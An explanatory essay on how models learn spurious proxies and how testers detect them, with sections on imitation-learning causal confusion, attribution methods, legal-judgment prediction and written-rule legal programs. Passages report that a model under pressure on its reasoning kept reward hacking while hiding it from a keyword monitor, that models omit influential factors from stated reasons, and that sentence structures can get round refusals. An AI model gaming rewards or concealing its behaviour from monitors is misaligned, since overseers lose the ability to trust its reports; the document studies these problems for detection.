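The 2020 paper gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can predict the book's moves by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. After it learns to follow the arrows, the book still contains everything it needs to learn chess, but training has no errors left to correct.

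In one of the paper's experiments, which used coloured digits, standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images but only 23.7% on test images in which the link between colour and label was mostly reversed. This is weak evidence for starvation, because colour was the better predictor in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour matched 80% to 90%.

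A second experiment, on photographs of celebrities, is more convincing because the true criterion is visible in the pictures. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,000 training photographs showed blond men. A standard network was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on its worst group, blond men. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy by three points. The photographs therefore contained enough information to do much better on blond men.

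A large learning rate can also counteract the effect. Suppose five cases in 100 conflict with the proxy, and a model that follows the proxy has a margin of 1 on the other 95 and −1 on these five. The five errors then make up 18% of the total loss. Multiplying all the scores by five would raise their share to 98%. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates make scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the proxy, so its confident errors come to dominate the loss and push the network towards the true feature. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the proxy and memorise the exceptions.

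In experiments with several kinds of network and dataset, larger learning rates reduced reliance on proxies, up to the point where training became unstable. In the artificial datasets, between 2.5% and 10% of training cases conflicted with the proxy. The mechanism needs such cases, so a larger learning rate could not help a bank whose records contained none.

Training can also create a proxy that was absent from the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one network selects a passage from a text and another decides from that passage alone. If the first network happens to select full stops from favourable beer reviews and something else from unfavourable ones, the second can learn that a full stop means a good review. In one test the first network selected 10% of each review at random, and the second still reached about 95%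 accuracy on the training reviews. A network trained on whole reviews got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so they contained little real information. The second network did poorly on new reviews, so an ordinary held-out test would have caught this error. But when the two networks train together for accuracy, they can reinforce a false link like the one between full stops and good reviews.

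### Causal confusion and the brake light

A proxy can also be an effect of the decision the model is supposed to copy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings closely. On the road, the model without the dashboard drives well, while the other brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is already on.

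Drivers keep the brake pressed for a while, so the brake light is a very good predictor of what they do next. Suppose a recording has 500 frames and the driver brakes for 50 of them in a row. A model that brakes whenever the light is on gets only two frames wrong, one where the driver starts braking and one where the driver stops, so its accuracy is 99.6%. When the model drives, the light comes on only if the model brakes. The light is off at the start, so the model never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

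In Pearl's notation, P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching on the light by hand would not make a driver brake. Testing on held-out recordings can't distinguish the two, since a human driver's braking controls the light in those too.

This is why more input can make a copy worse. The extra information lets the model predict the recorded actions better, but from something that stops being a reliable guide when the model takes over. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation by Wang and others in which two models differed only in whether they saw the car's recent path:

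| Model's input | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot, but the model that predicted the recordings better drove only about half as far. When De Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous move on the screen in the video game Pong, the model likewise got better at predicting held-out moves but worse at playing.

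Similar traces of a decision appear in other records. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink would be missing if the model were used before a doctor examined the patient. Similarly, if a bank's files included the date of the refusal letter, a model could reproduce past decisions perfectly from that field, but the field would be empty for every new applicant.

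*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats the repetition of previous actions as a widespread form of causal confusion. Causal confusion remains a hazard in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form has needed either its own repair or burdensome further questioning of the expert, and that no repair for one form has been shown to work on another. Not all researchers accept the causal diagnosis, and one earlier paper instead blamed distribution shift caused by feedback. Under either diagnosis, more recordings may not help. In one design analysed in the 2026 paper, the network can reproduce part of the expert's action exactly by copying an input, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

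### Larger models and varied pretraining

Many of these experiments used small networks or artificial data. A large model should have fewer problems if it has first trained on a vast and varied collection of data, a stage known as pretraining. Such a model has seen many more exceptions and may already represent the true criterion well.

D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image classifier with extensive pretraining. It did better on average than a smaller one, with 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images compared with 19.7%. But its training was still underspecified, because the accuracy of the 30 copies they trained varied much more on stress tests than on ordinary images. With altered contrast, for example, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

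More data can also make a complex rule worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible, counting the bits that describe the rule and those that describe its exceptions. Suppose the proxy takes 10 bits to describe and the true rule takes 100. If the proxy is wrong in 5% of cases, describing its exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per case, so the true rule gives a shorter total description after about 315 cases. If the proxy is wrong in 1% of cases, the true rule needs about 1,100 cases to do so, and if the proxy is never wrong, the true rule never does. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks learned rules in the predicted order on partly artificial data. They also identify situations in which more data does harm by leading a model to learn a complex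 but unreliable cue.

Studies of language models give less reason for optimism. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three sizes of the Tülu 3 model (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental links from them. For instance, a fictional character's backstory in a maths question triggered a particular format for the solution. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear improvement with size. A bank that fine-tuned a large model on its own records could have the same problem. The model might have learned about affordability in pretraining, but if the records contained no exceptions to the district rule, nothing in them would count against using the district.

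*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) likewise reports that accidental associations in training text cause confident errors that persist in larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 kinds of misleading association, and found that even the best models often relied on these associations. Fine-tuning on artificial examples lowered the models' overall performance but helped them with kinds of association they had not seen before, which supports the case for varied training.

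*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that people can exploit this to get around the models' refusals. This explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on the dataset containing the association. They also did not test reasoning models, so their results don't show whether working through a problem in writing before answering reduces reliance on the association.

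## Methods for detecting the proxies a model uses

Dedicated test sets can reveal a proxy that ordinary held-out tests miss, but only if an expert already knows which condition to test. Other methods require less prior knowledge. Interpreting a ranking of features requires knowing which features the rule uses, and searching a model's code requires a suspected attribute. A lawyer who reviews a list of words only has to recognise an irrelevant one, and some recent methods start without a suspected proxy.

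### Feature attribution with SHAP and LIME

Feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to a particular decision. One common tool, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the features of a case one at a time, filling in the hidden ones with values from other cases. It records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because a feature's effect can depend on the order, SHAP averages its effect over all possible orders or approximates that average.

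For a weighted sum the calculation is simple. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. For example, the loan model that adds 1,000 to the score of anyone from Z refuses the commuter G with a score of 100. The average score of the six applicants in the bank's records is about 392, and the difference breaks down as follows:

| Feature | G's value | Average value | Weight | Contribution to G's score |
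|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 1,633 | −1 | −767 |
| Monthly instalment | 500 | 508 | 3 | −25 |
| Lives in Z | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | +500 |

Scores above zero mean refusal, so the district changed the decision to refusal. Anyone who knows that the officers ignore addresses can see from this table that the model is wrong to use the district.

LIME, another common tool, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights describe how the model behaves near that case. Steging and colleagues recount an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a model labelled a husky as a wolf because of snow in the background.

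They then tried both tools on networks trained on the invented hospital-visit benefit. They averaged SHAP values over 500 ordinary cases for each network and also looked at 120 individual LIME explanations, which did not contradict the SHAP results. The condition on distance and patient type gave the most telling result:

| Training data | Accuracy on the distance condition | SHAP values for distance and patient type |
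|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, several failures possible | 50% | Distance no higher than noise, patient type not in the top 20 |
| 2,400 cases, one failure each | 86% | High |
| 50,000 cases, several failures possible | 64% | High |
| 50,000 cases, one failure each | 97% | High |

SHAP exposed the worst network and picked out most of the relevant features from among 52 noise features. But the network in the third row got more than a third of the distance cases wrong, and its SHAP values looked much like those of the nearly perfect network in the last row. Steging and colleagues conclude that these tools can expose a faulty rationale but can't guarantee that a rationale is sound.

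An attribution measures how strongly the output depends on a feature, but the rule also specifies how the features combine. A network could get the distance condition backwards, paying in-patients who are far away and out-patients who are near. If all four combinations of distance and patient type are equally common, this network's output depends on those two features exactly as strongly as a correct network's does, yet it is wrong about every claimant who meets the other conditions.

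A low average contribution from sex also doesn't show whether the network learned the different pension ages. Sex affects eligibility only for people between 60 and 65, about one in twenty if ages run evenly from 0 to 100, so this average should be small even in a perfect network.

### Searching a model for a component that stands in for a trait

Someone who suspects that a model uses a proxy for a particular attribute can look for a part of the model that reconstructs that attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program and examines every expression in it. An expression counts as proxy use of a protected trait, such as race, if its association with the trait and its influence on the model's output both pass set thresholds.

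The first threshold, ε, is for association. If X is the output of the expression and Z is the trait, their association is

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The scale is severe. If half the population belongs to a group and a yes/no expression matches membership 90% of the time in both directions, the association is only about 0.36.

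The second threshold, δ, is for influence. The method replaces the expression's output for one person with its output for another person chosen at random, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Influence is the probability that this replacement changes the decision.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the need to measure both association and influence with a bank that hides its use of race. In mostly Black postcodes, its model refuses applicants who show strong interest in a loan and accepts those who show little. In mostly White postcodes, it does the reverse. Suppose that half the applicants live in each kind of postcode, that half of each group show strong interest, and that postcode identifies race perfectly. The model then accepts 50% of each group, so comparing acceptance rates does not reveal the use of race, although the Black applicants it accepts are the ones least likely to take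 the loan. The expression "lives in a mostly Black postcode" has an association of 1 with race. Its influence on the decision is 0.5, because replacing an applicant's value with that of a randomly chosen applicant changes the value half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

Now suppose the bank accepts everyone from one mostly Black and one mostly White postcode of equal size, and refuses everyone from two others like them. The expression that picks out the accepted postcodes also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is 0, so the model uses postcode without using it as a proxy for race. The method measures association in both directions because a postcode can predict race here too, even though race can't predict which postcodes the bank accepts.

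Datta and colleagues also tried the method on a dataset of about 48,000 people. They removed gender from the inputs and trained a decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions) to predict who earned more than $50,000, treating a high predicted income as a granted loan. The search flagged the tree's first question, which used a field called "relationship" with values such as "husband" and "wife". Their repair procedure replaces expressions with constants until nothing exceeds the thresholds, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. In this case, it kept the relationship question and replaced a question about education further down the tree, which reduced the relationship question's influence.

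Setting the thresholds is difficult because cases worth examining can have very small associations. A model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications had, as a whole, an association with gender of 0.005, and its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had one of 0.020. A lender might justify asking about joblessness. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to a person, whom they call an oracle.

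Datta and colleagues' search for proxies needs the model's code and a dataset that records the trait, and lenders often lack such a dataset. The search can miss a proxy spread over many expressions if each has little influence alone. Datta and colleagues say that a deep neural network would be prohibitively large if written in the language their method uses, so the method suits decision trees and weighted sums better than the models most likely to contain hidden proxies.

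In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use feature attribution to test whether a neural network that classifies images relies on a suspected attribute. To check whether a model that diagnoses disease uses cues to a patient's sex, they train a second diagnostic model on data balanced by sex and a third model to predict sex. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance to each model and correlate the rankings. The first model probably uses cues to sex if its ranking matches the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced model's ranking would suggest.

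This could help where experts can't see the cue. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly the attribute and the label were linked in the training data. But they are only correlations, and two models may rely on the same region for different reasons.

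### A lawyer's review of predictive words

Often nobody suspects a particular proxy in advance, but an expert would recognise one on sight. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) used expert knowledge in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* to examine models that predict whether the court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The models were given only the part of each judgment that sets out the facts.

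One word that helped predict the label was "represented", which appeared in 68% of the training cases labelled as non-violations and only 17% of those labelled as violations. The two classes were almost equal in size, so a rule that predicts "no violation" when the word appears and "violation" when it doesn't would be right about 75% of the time.

The cause was the layout of the documents. Of the 3,549 non-violation cases, 2,608 were applications that the court had declared inadmissible, for instance because they were filed too late. In those documents, the facts section usually opens with the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, the same details are in a separate section that the dataset leaves out. The missing section also shifted the paragraph numbers, so the facts began at paragraph 6.1 on average in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases.

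The researchers looked for such words by training a very small decision tree to predict the outcome from the words in the text. They noted the words the tree used, removed them from the data and trained another tree, repeating this several times. A lawyer who specialises in the court then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and spurious ones. The spurious list for this task included "represented", "national", "mr", "lawyer" and "paragraph". Sorting the words took the lawyer much less work than annotating thousands of cases would have.

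The neural models relied on the same cues. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped their predictions. A model trained with paragraph numbers scored 81.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure, but only 51.2 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases.

They then tried to remove the cues from the models by adversarial training. Small additional networks, called discriminators, use the main model's internal encoding of a case to predict the country being sued, the length of the text and whether the spurious words are present. Training adjusts the main model so that it still predicts the outcome but the discriminators fail.

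The researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced a model's predictions with those a lawyer considered relevant. If the lawyer had marked five paragraphs, they took the model's top five and counted the matches. On the test cases, 29.7% of the original model's top paragraphs matched the lawyer's, barely more than the 28.2% expected by chance. Removing the paragraph numbers raised this to 31.5%, and adversarial training raised it to 34.5%. The macro-F1 score stayed at about 81.5, so it did not reflect the closer agreement with the lawyer.

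The improvement is small, and it rests on 50 cases, 25 of them in the test set, annotated by one lawyer who already knew many of the decisions. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the models came to rely on other spurious cues that their method could not find. The small trees pick out single words, so they work best when a few words provide most of the predictive information. When the task was to predict which rights the applicant had invoked, removing the most predictive words barely reduced the trees' performance, because many other words on the same topic could replace them.

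The lawyer's judgement also depends on the threshold for calling a word spurious. The test was whether a word, taken alone, could form part of legal reasoning. By that test the lawyer classed "religious" as spurious in one task, because restrictions related to religion can arise under several articles of the Convention, but another lawyer might not have done so.

### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

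A tester who is sure that a particular fact should make no difference can change it and see whether the model's decision changes. The tester doesn't need access to the model's code or the correct answer for either case, because a difference between the two decisions reveals a problem.

The result depends heavily on which cases are tested. Of the six applicants in the bank's records, the model that adds a 1,000 penalty for living in Z accepts D, E and F, but would refuse all three if their district were changed to Z. It refuses A, B and C wherever they live, because their incomes are too low. If the bank tested only applicants whom the model had refused, who are the most likely to complain, it might conclude from these three that the district had no effect.

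Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, asked legal experts which small changes to the text of a European Court case should leave the judgment unchanged. They then masked single words or punctuation marks and counted how many predictions changed. Masking one word changed 18.1% of the predictions of a model called Longformer and 0.3% of those of Legal-BERT, a model trained on legal texts. Ordinary test scores gave little hint of this difference, at 71.0 for Longformer and 72.3 for Legal-BERT. (The paper's discussion says that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.4% of Legal-BERT's judgments, which does not match its detailed results.)

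The low figure for Legal-BERT doesn't show that it learned the law. Masking one word will rarely change the model's prediction if a cue appears several times in a document or if several cues point the same way. A model that relied on text length would also get a low figure, since masking a word leaves the length almost unchanged.

### Discovery without a suspect

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for suspects and the test of whether a model uses them. They applied their system mainly to language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four steps:

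1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't be necessary for the task. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for negative words in the second sentence.
2. The system keeps the patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would explain, and checks that the association holds up in a separate part of the data.
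3. It looks at cases in which the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. A model that relies on the pattern should still choose that label unusually often.
4. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. The short program confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than a minimum amount, the system concludes that the model uses the pattern.

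Ten patterns remained after the second step. The fourth step confirmed nine of them for a model called BERT and six for its successor, RoBERTa. They included word overlap between the two sentences and negation, which researchers had already identified by hand. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model relied on it. Even a strong association in the records is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

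In a second dataset, of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the system found patterns covering six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". A simple search for the ten most predictive words found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain BERT's final layer on balanced groups of comments, which raised its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate from 59.0% to 71.8%. This is about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups, which suggests that the patterns mattered in practice.

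On film reviews, the system found words strongly associated with praise or criticism, but step four confirmed none of the 13 it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because the task measures such words. However, the result is less informative than it looks, because removing "wonderful" while keeping the review favourable leaves other favourable words in place. The model's answer should therefore barely change even if it relies entirely on such words.

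UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can check, so it misses cues such as a writer's style. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. When several patterns occurred in one text, the system usually removed them together, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit.

Another approach is to read a model's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers compute for each case, as the discriminators in the European Court study do. If a discriminator can predict from the activations which country is being sued, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Achara and colleagues cite research showing that clinical models often encoded age or sex, but that this did not always lead to unfair predictions. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the decision changes.

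Altering a model's activations cleanly is hard. Ravuru and Srivastava tried erasing the directions in BERT's activations associated with the confirmed patterns. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell by about 15 percentage points, perhaps because the same directions also carried information the model needed. Most activation methods also require someone to suspect a particular proxy in advance. Someone had to specify which words the discriminators should look for, and methods based on "concept activation vectors" need someone to supply the concepts. Ravuru and Srivastava mention one system for images that finds directions without being given concepts, but it doesn't describe them in readable terms.

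### Whether a model's stated reasons name the cue

The reasoning a language model writes before it answers can omit cues that affected its decision, so a reader cannot rely on it to find proxies. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, the reasoning contained no sign of the effects of race and sex.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for factors that influence a model's decisions without being mentioned, and did not choose the factors beforehand. They gave seven language models three tasks: screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. Another language model read 30 cases from each task and suggested factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, their system produced two versions of many cases, one emphasising the factor and one removing it.

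The analysis counts only pairs in which the decision changed. Language models can be inconsistent, so some decisions will flip by chance. If the factor is irrelevant, about as many should flip each way. The system flags a factor if the imbalance is statistically significant and the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses to the pairs that flipped.

In the loan task, for example, the system added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals across 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one response, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.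 Someone who read either response alone would have found a plausible financial reason for the decision.

The system also found influences that earlier researchers had not tested, including the formality of an applicant's writing. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points and usually did not mention this. About a third of the flagged effects are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Some of the generated cases were also odd, such as one with an applicant called Miguel Garcia who had a Hindu affiliation.

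An honest explanation makes a spurious proxy easier to find but does not improve the decision. If a model wrote "refused because the applicant lives in Z", the reader would know about the proxy at once. Arcuschin and colleagues would not count this proxy, however, because their method looks only for influences that models leave out of their explanations.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence that training a model not to write about shortcuts hides the behaviour. The passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. Terms related to hacking became 61%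 less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown an improvement because it would have missed the unmentioned hacks.

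In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline. This was one small run, and reward hacking differs from using a district to predict a refusal, but a bank that penalised its model for mentioning districts would take the same risk. It is safer to put no pressure on the reasoning and to test the decisions with paired cases.

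### How much independent knowledge a tester needs

The experiments on the hospital-visit benefit suggest that nobody can judge whether a model's rule is sound without knowledge of the domain from outside the model and its records. Most of the evidence supports this. SHAP can show that a model uses the district, but only someone who knows the officers' rule can tell that it shouldn't. Datta and colleagues leave the final decision to a person, and Arcuschin and colleagues say that whether an influence is inappropriate depends on the context.

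UNMASK also depends on knowledge of the task, although no human expert takes part. The language model that proposes the patterns has to identify which ones are unnecessary for the task, using what it learned in training. General knowledge of English is enough to recognize that a negative word doesn't prove a contradiction, but it would not reveal that a benefit requires four years of contributions out of five. The same procedure could therefore easily overlook a missing condition in an unfamiliar area of law.

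A tester needs much less knowledge to show that a model is unsound than to show that it is sound. Finding that the model relies on one irrelevant fact can be enough to show that it is unsound. The lawyer in the European Court study, for example, didn't need a complete theory of human rights law to reject "represented". To show that a model is sound, the tester has to know every condition and check how the conditions combine.

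Testers can find some errors without knowing the domain. If two models trained on the same records decide a case differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did on altered pictures, at least one has failed to learn the rule. These disagreements show which cases would be most useful to put to an expert, but not which model is wrong. The comparison finds nothing if all the models have learned the same proxy, as one would expect in the asthma case.

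The expert may not need to state the rule either. The bank could ask its officers to decide the made-up applications in a dedicated test set and compare the model's answers with theirs, even if the officers couldn't explain their decisions. The claim is therefore too strong if "knowledge" means a written list of conditions. The tester needs an up-to-date source of correct answers for cases that the records don't cover. Officers who still apply an outdated threshold would approve a model that does the same.

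## How systems with written rules differ from trained models

A benefits office can write down its eligibility conditions and have a program apply them, instead of training a model on its officers' past decisions. Because the program doesn't infer its rules from examples, it can't accidentally learn to use an applicant's district or surname as a proxy. But people can still write a bad proxy into the rules, and someone has to supply the facts of each case.

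### A citizenship decision, step by step

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of a British statute into rules that a computer can apply. They used the programming language Prolog, in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act covers children born in the UK. In simplified form, it becomes three rules:

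```
X becomes a citizen on date D under 1(1) if
    X was born in the UK on D, and
    D is 1 January 1983 or later, and
    X has a qualifying parent on D.
```

X has a qualifying parent on D if
    P is a parent of X, and P is a British citizen on D.

X has a qualifying parent on D if
    P is a parent of X, and P is settled in the UK on D.
```

The last two rules are alternatives, so a parent who meets either one is enough.

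The program works backwards from the question. In the paper's example, a user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The first rule requires a date and place of birth, so the program prompts the user for them, and the user enters 3 May 1983 and the UK. When prompted for a parent, the user names William as the father and confirms that on 31 December 1982, the day before the Act took effect, William was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. Another section made such people British citizens, so William qualifies and Peter was a citizen under section 1(1).

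The user can type "why" at any question to see which rule uses the answer, and "how" at the end to see the rules and facts behind the conclusion. Unlike SHAP values or a language model's written reasoning, the Prolog explanation lists the steps the program actually carried out, so anyone who disputes the result can look for a wrong fact or a wrong or missing rule.

### Amending the Act and the program

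Parliament later added subsection (1A), which makes a child a citizen if a parent is in the armed forces. A programmer can add it as one new rule:

```
X becomes a citizen on date D under 1(1A) if
    X was born in the UK or a qualifying territory on D, and
    D is the relevant day or later, and
    P is a parent of X, and P is in the armed forces on D.
```

The three earlier rules stay unchanged, and so does the decision about Peter. The program gives the right answer for soldiers' children from the first day, before any official has decided such a case. A model trained on older decisions would have no examples of the new rule, and its training data would include refusals that are now wrong.

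Even this amendment affects other rules. Sections 1(3) and 1(4) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* let some people born in the UK register as citizens if they are not already citizens under earlier subsections, and both sections now list (1A) among those subsections. Extending citizenship by birth to certain overseas territories required new words in five places in subsections (1) and (2) alone.

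Sergot and colleagues met a harder case while still writing the program. Their early rules treated parenthood as permanent. Then they reached section 47, under which a child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects who counts as the father. Parenthood now depended on the date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Once the program had hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy.

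Judges can also change a rule, and *Accommodating Change*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, shows how to edit a program when they do. US police can sometimes search a car without a warrant. One reason is that the car could drive away, and another is that people expect less privacy in a car than at home. If courts require both reasons, the program joins them with "and". If courts decide that either is enough, a programmer changes "and" to "or", and the exception covers more searches. Adding a reason that is new to the law takes more work, because the program needs new conditions and new facts about each case. Privacy, for example, played no part in the original 1925 decision on car searches but was well established by 1976.

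In all these examples, a reviewer can compare the old and new text to see what changed. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that affect many decisions, so its maintainers have to test for side effects without knowing which decisions to check.

### Bench-Capon's argument for written rules

Bench-Capon, whose networks had ignored the pension age, argued about 26 years later that legal decisions still need "Good Old Fashioned AI and Law", in which lawyers and computer scientists write the rules together. He based this argument on several differences between law and the fields where machine learning does well.

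Machine learning learns from past decisions, but a judge in a hard case may make a new rule, which is supposed to govern later cases. The rule that best fits past decisions may therefore not be the one the judge applies. Neither a trained model nor a written-rule system can foresee the new rule, but once it has been announced, a programmer can add it to the written-rule system without waiting for more decisions. Written-rule systems have a greater advantage with legislation, because the new text is usually available before it takes effect.

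Bench-Capon also holds that success in law is not statistical. When a judge makes a rule, the rule correctly decides the case in hand because the judge has the authority to say what the law is. Whether the rule succeeds depends on later courts accepting it, so it makes little sense to give the judge a mark of 79%. This argument is convincing for appeal courts but less so for routine benefit claims, where the statute often settles the answer and Bench-Capon counts officials' mistakes too. If officials get half of their decisions wrong, a program that gets 20% wrong could be an improvement. Bench-Capon replies that a high error rate among officials is a problem to fix, and that knowingly introducing an error-prone system would be unacceptable.

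Explanations matter because the losing side is entitled to reasons. Bench-Capon cites a program that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, whose only explanations were lists of influential words. One list for predicting violations included "January", "February" and "September", which no lawyer would use as an argument. The nationality program does much better, but it meets only part of Bench-Capon's standard, because a full legal explanation also includes why a rule is the right one to follow, and "how" can only show that the rule is in the program.

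Some legal scholars doubt that it matters how a system reaches its decisions. Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* discusses Eugene Volokh's proposal to let AI replace judges if its written opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Volokh would not require the system to follow legal rules internally, as long as its decisions conform to them. But a panel that saw only ordinary claims would have approved of Bench-Capon's hospital-visit networks, so judging a system by its output is reasonable only if the panel also uses dedicated test sets.

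Cases also don't carry equal weight, because courts prefer recent decisions to old ones, and some old decisions apply doctrines that courts have since abandoned or overturned. Someone has to remove or mark the outdated decisions before training, which takes the same expertise as writing the rules and leaves fewer examples. Systems with written rules can work with very few cases. HYPO, an early program for legal argument, used fewer than 30, and researchers have built reasonable theories of disputes over wild animals from about six. This advantage is now somewhat smaller, because a language model already trained on a large amount of text may need only a few examples or a description of the rule.

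Finally, past decisions contain errors and bias, which a model can learn. Bench-Capon argues that people can inspect explicit rules and reject the biased ones. A British program that forecast retirement pensions greatly reduced the error rate in those forecasts. But the benefit depends mainly on where the rules come from, because rules taken from interviews with officials could inherit those officials' mistakes, which rules taken from a statute avoid.

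### Whether written rules are still more accurate

Bench-Capon wrote around 2019 that programs trained to predict legal decisions had long been stuck at about 80% accuracy, while written-rule systems often exceeded 90%. The comparison was uneven even then, because the European Court program worked from the text of judgments, whereas people had usually picked out the relevant factors for the written-rule systems beforehand. Part of the gap therefore came from the difficulty of finding those factors in the text.

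More recent results don't support a general ranking. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to classify 64 short descriptions of evidence as hearsay or not. (Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts.) The models scored 79.7% to 82.8% without written rules, and 90.6% to 93.8% with rules that the researchers had revised twice using 30 other cases.

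Written rules improved results by about ten points, as Bench-Capon might have expected, but a trained model applied them and worked directly from the text. The test is small, and revising the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers only from 57 to 59.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on models that apply written moderation policies acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than those models. Bench-Capon's ranking therefore no longer holds as a general claim. Written rules still make decisions easier to explain and are easier to amend, even when they are less accurate.

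### Vague terms and experts' time

The Nationality Act requires some applicants to be of "good character" but does not define the term. Sergot and colleagues let the program give a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", which leaves the hardest part, judging his character, to an official. They also considered rules of thumb drawn from past cases. A programmer might replace good character with having no convictions in the last ten years. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would be a proxy, and wrong about a persistent fraudster whom nobody had caught.

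Precise wording can also cause mistakes. Under section 1(2), officials must presume that an abandoned newborn has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a carelessly written version of the program would therefore treat them as not qualifying and wrongly deny the baby citizenship. Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and made the program prompt the user for the parents' status once both were known.

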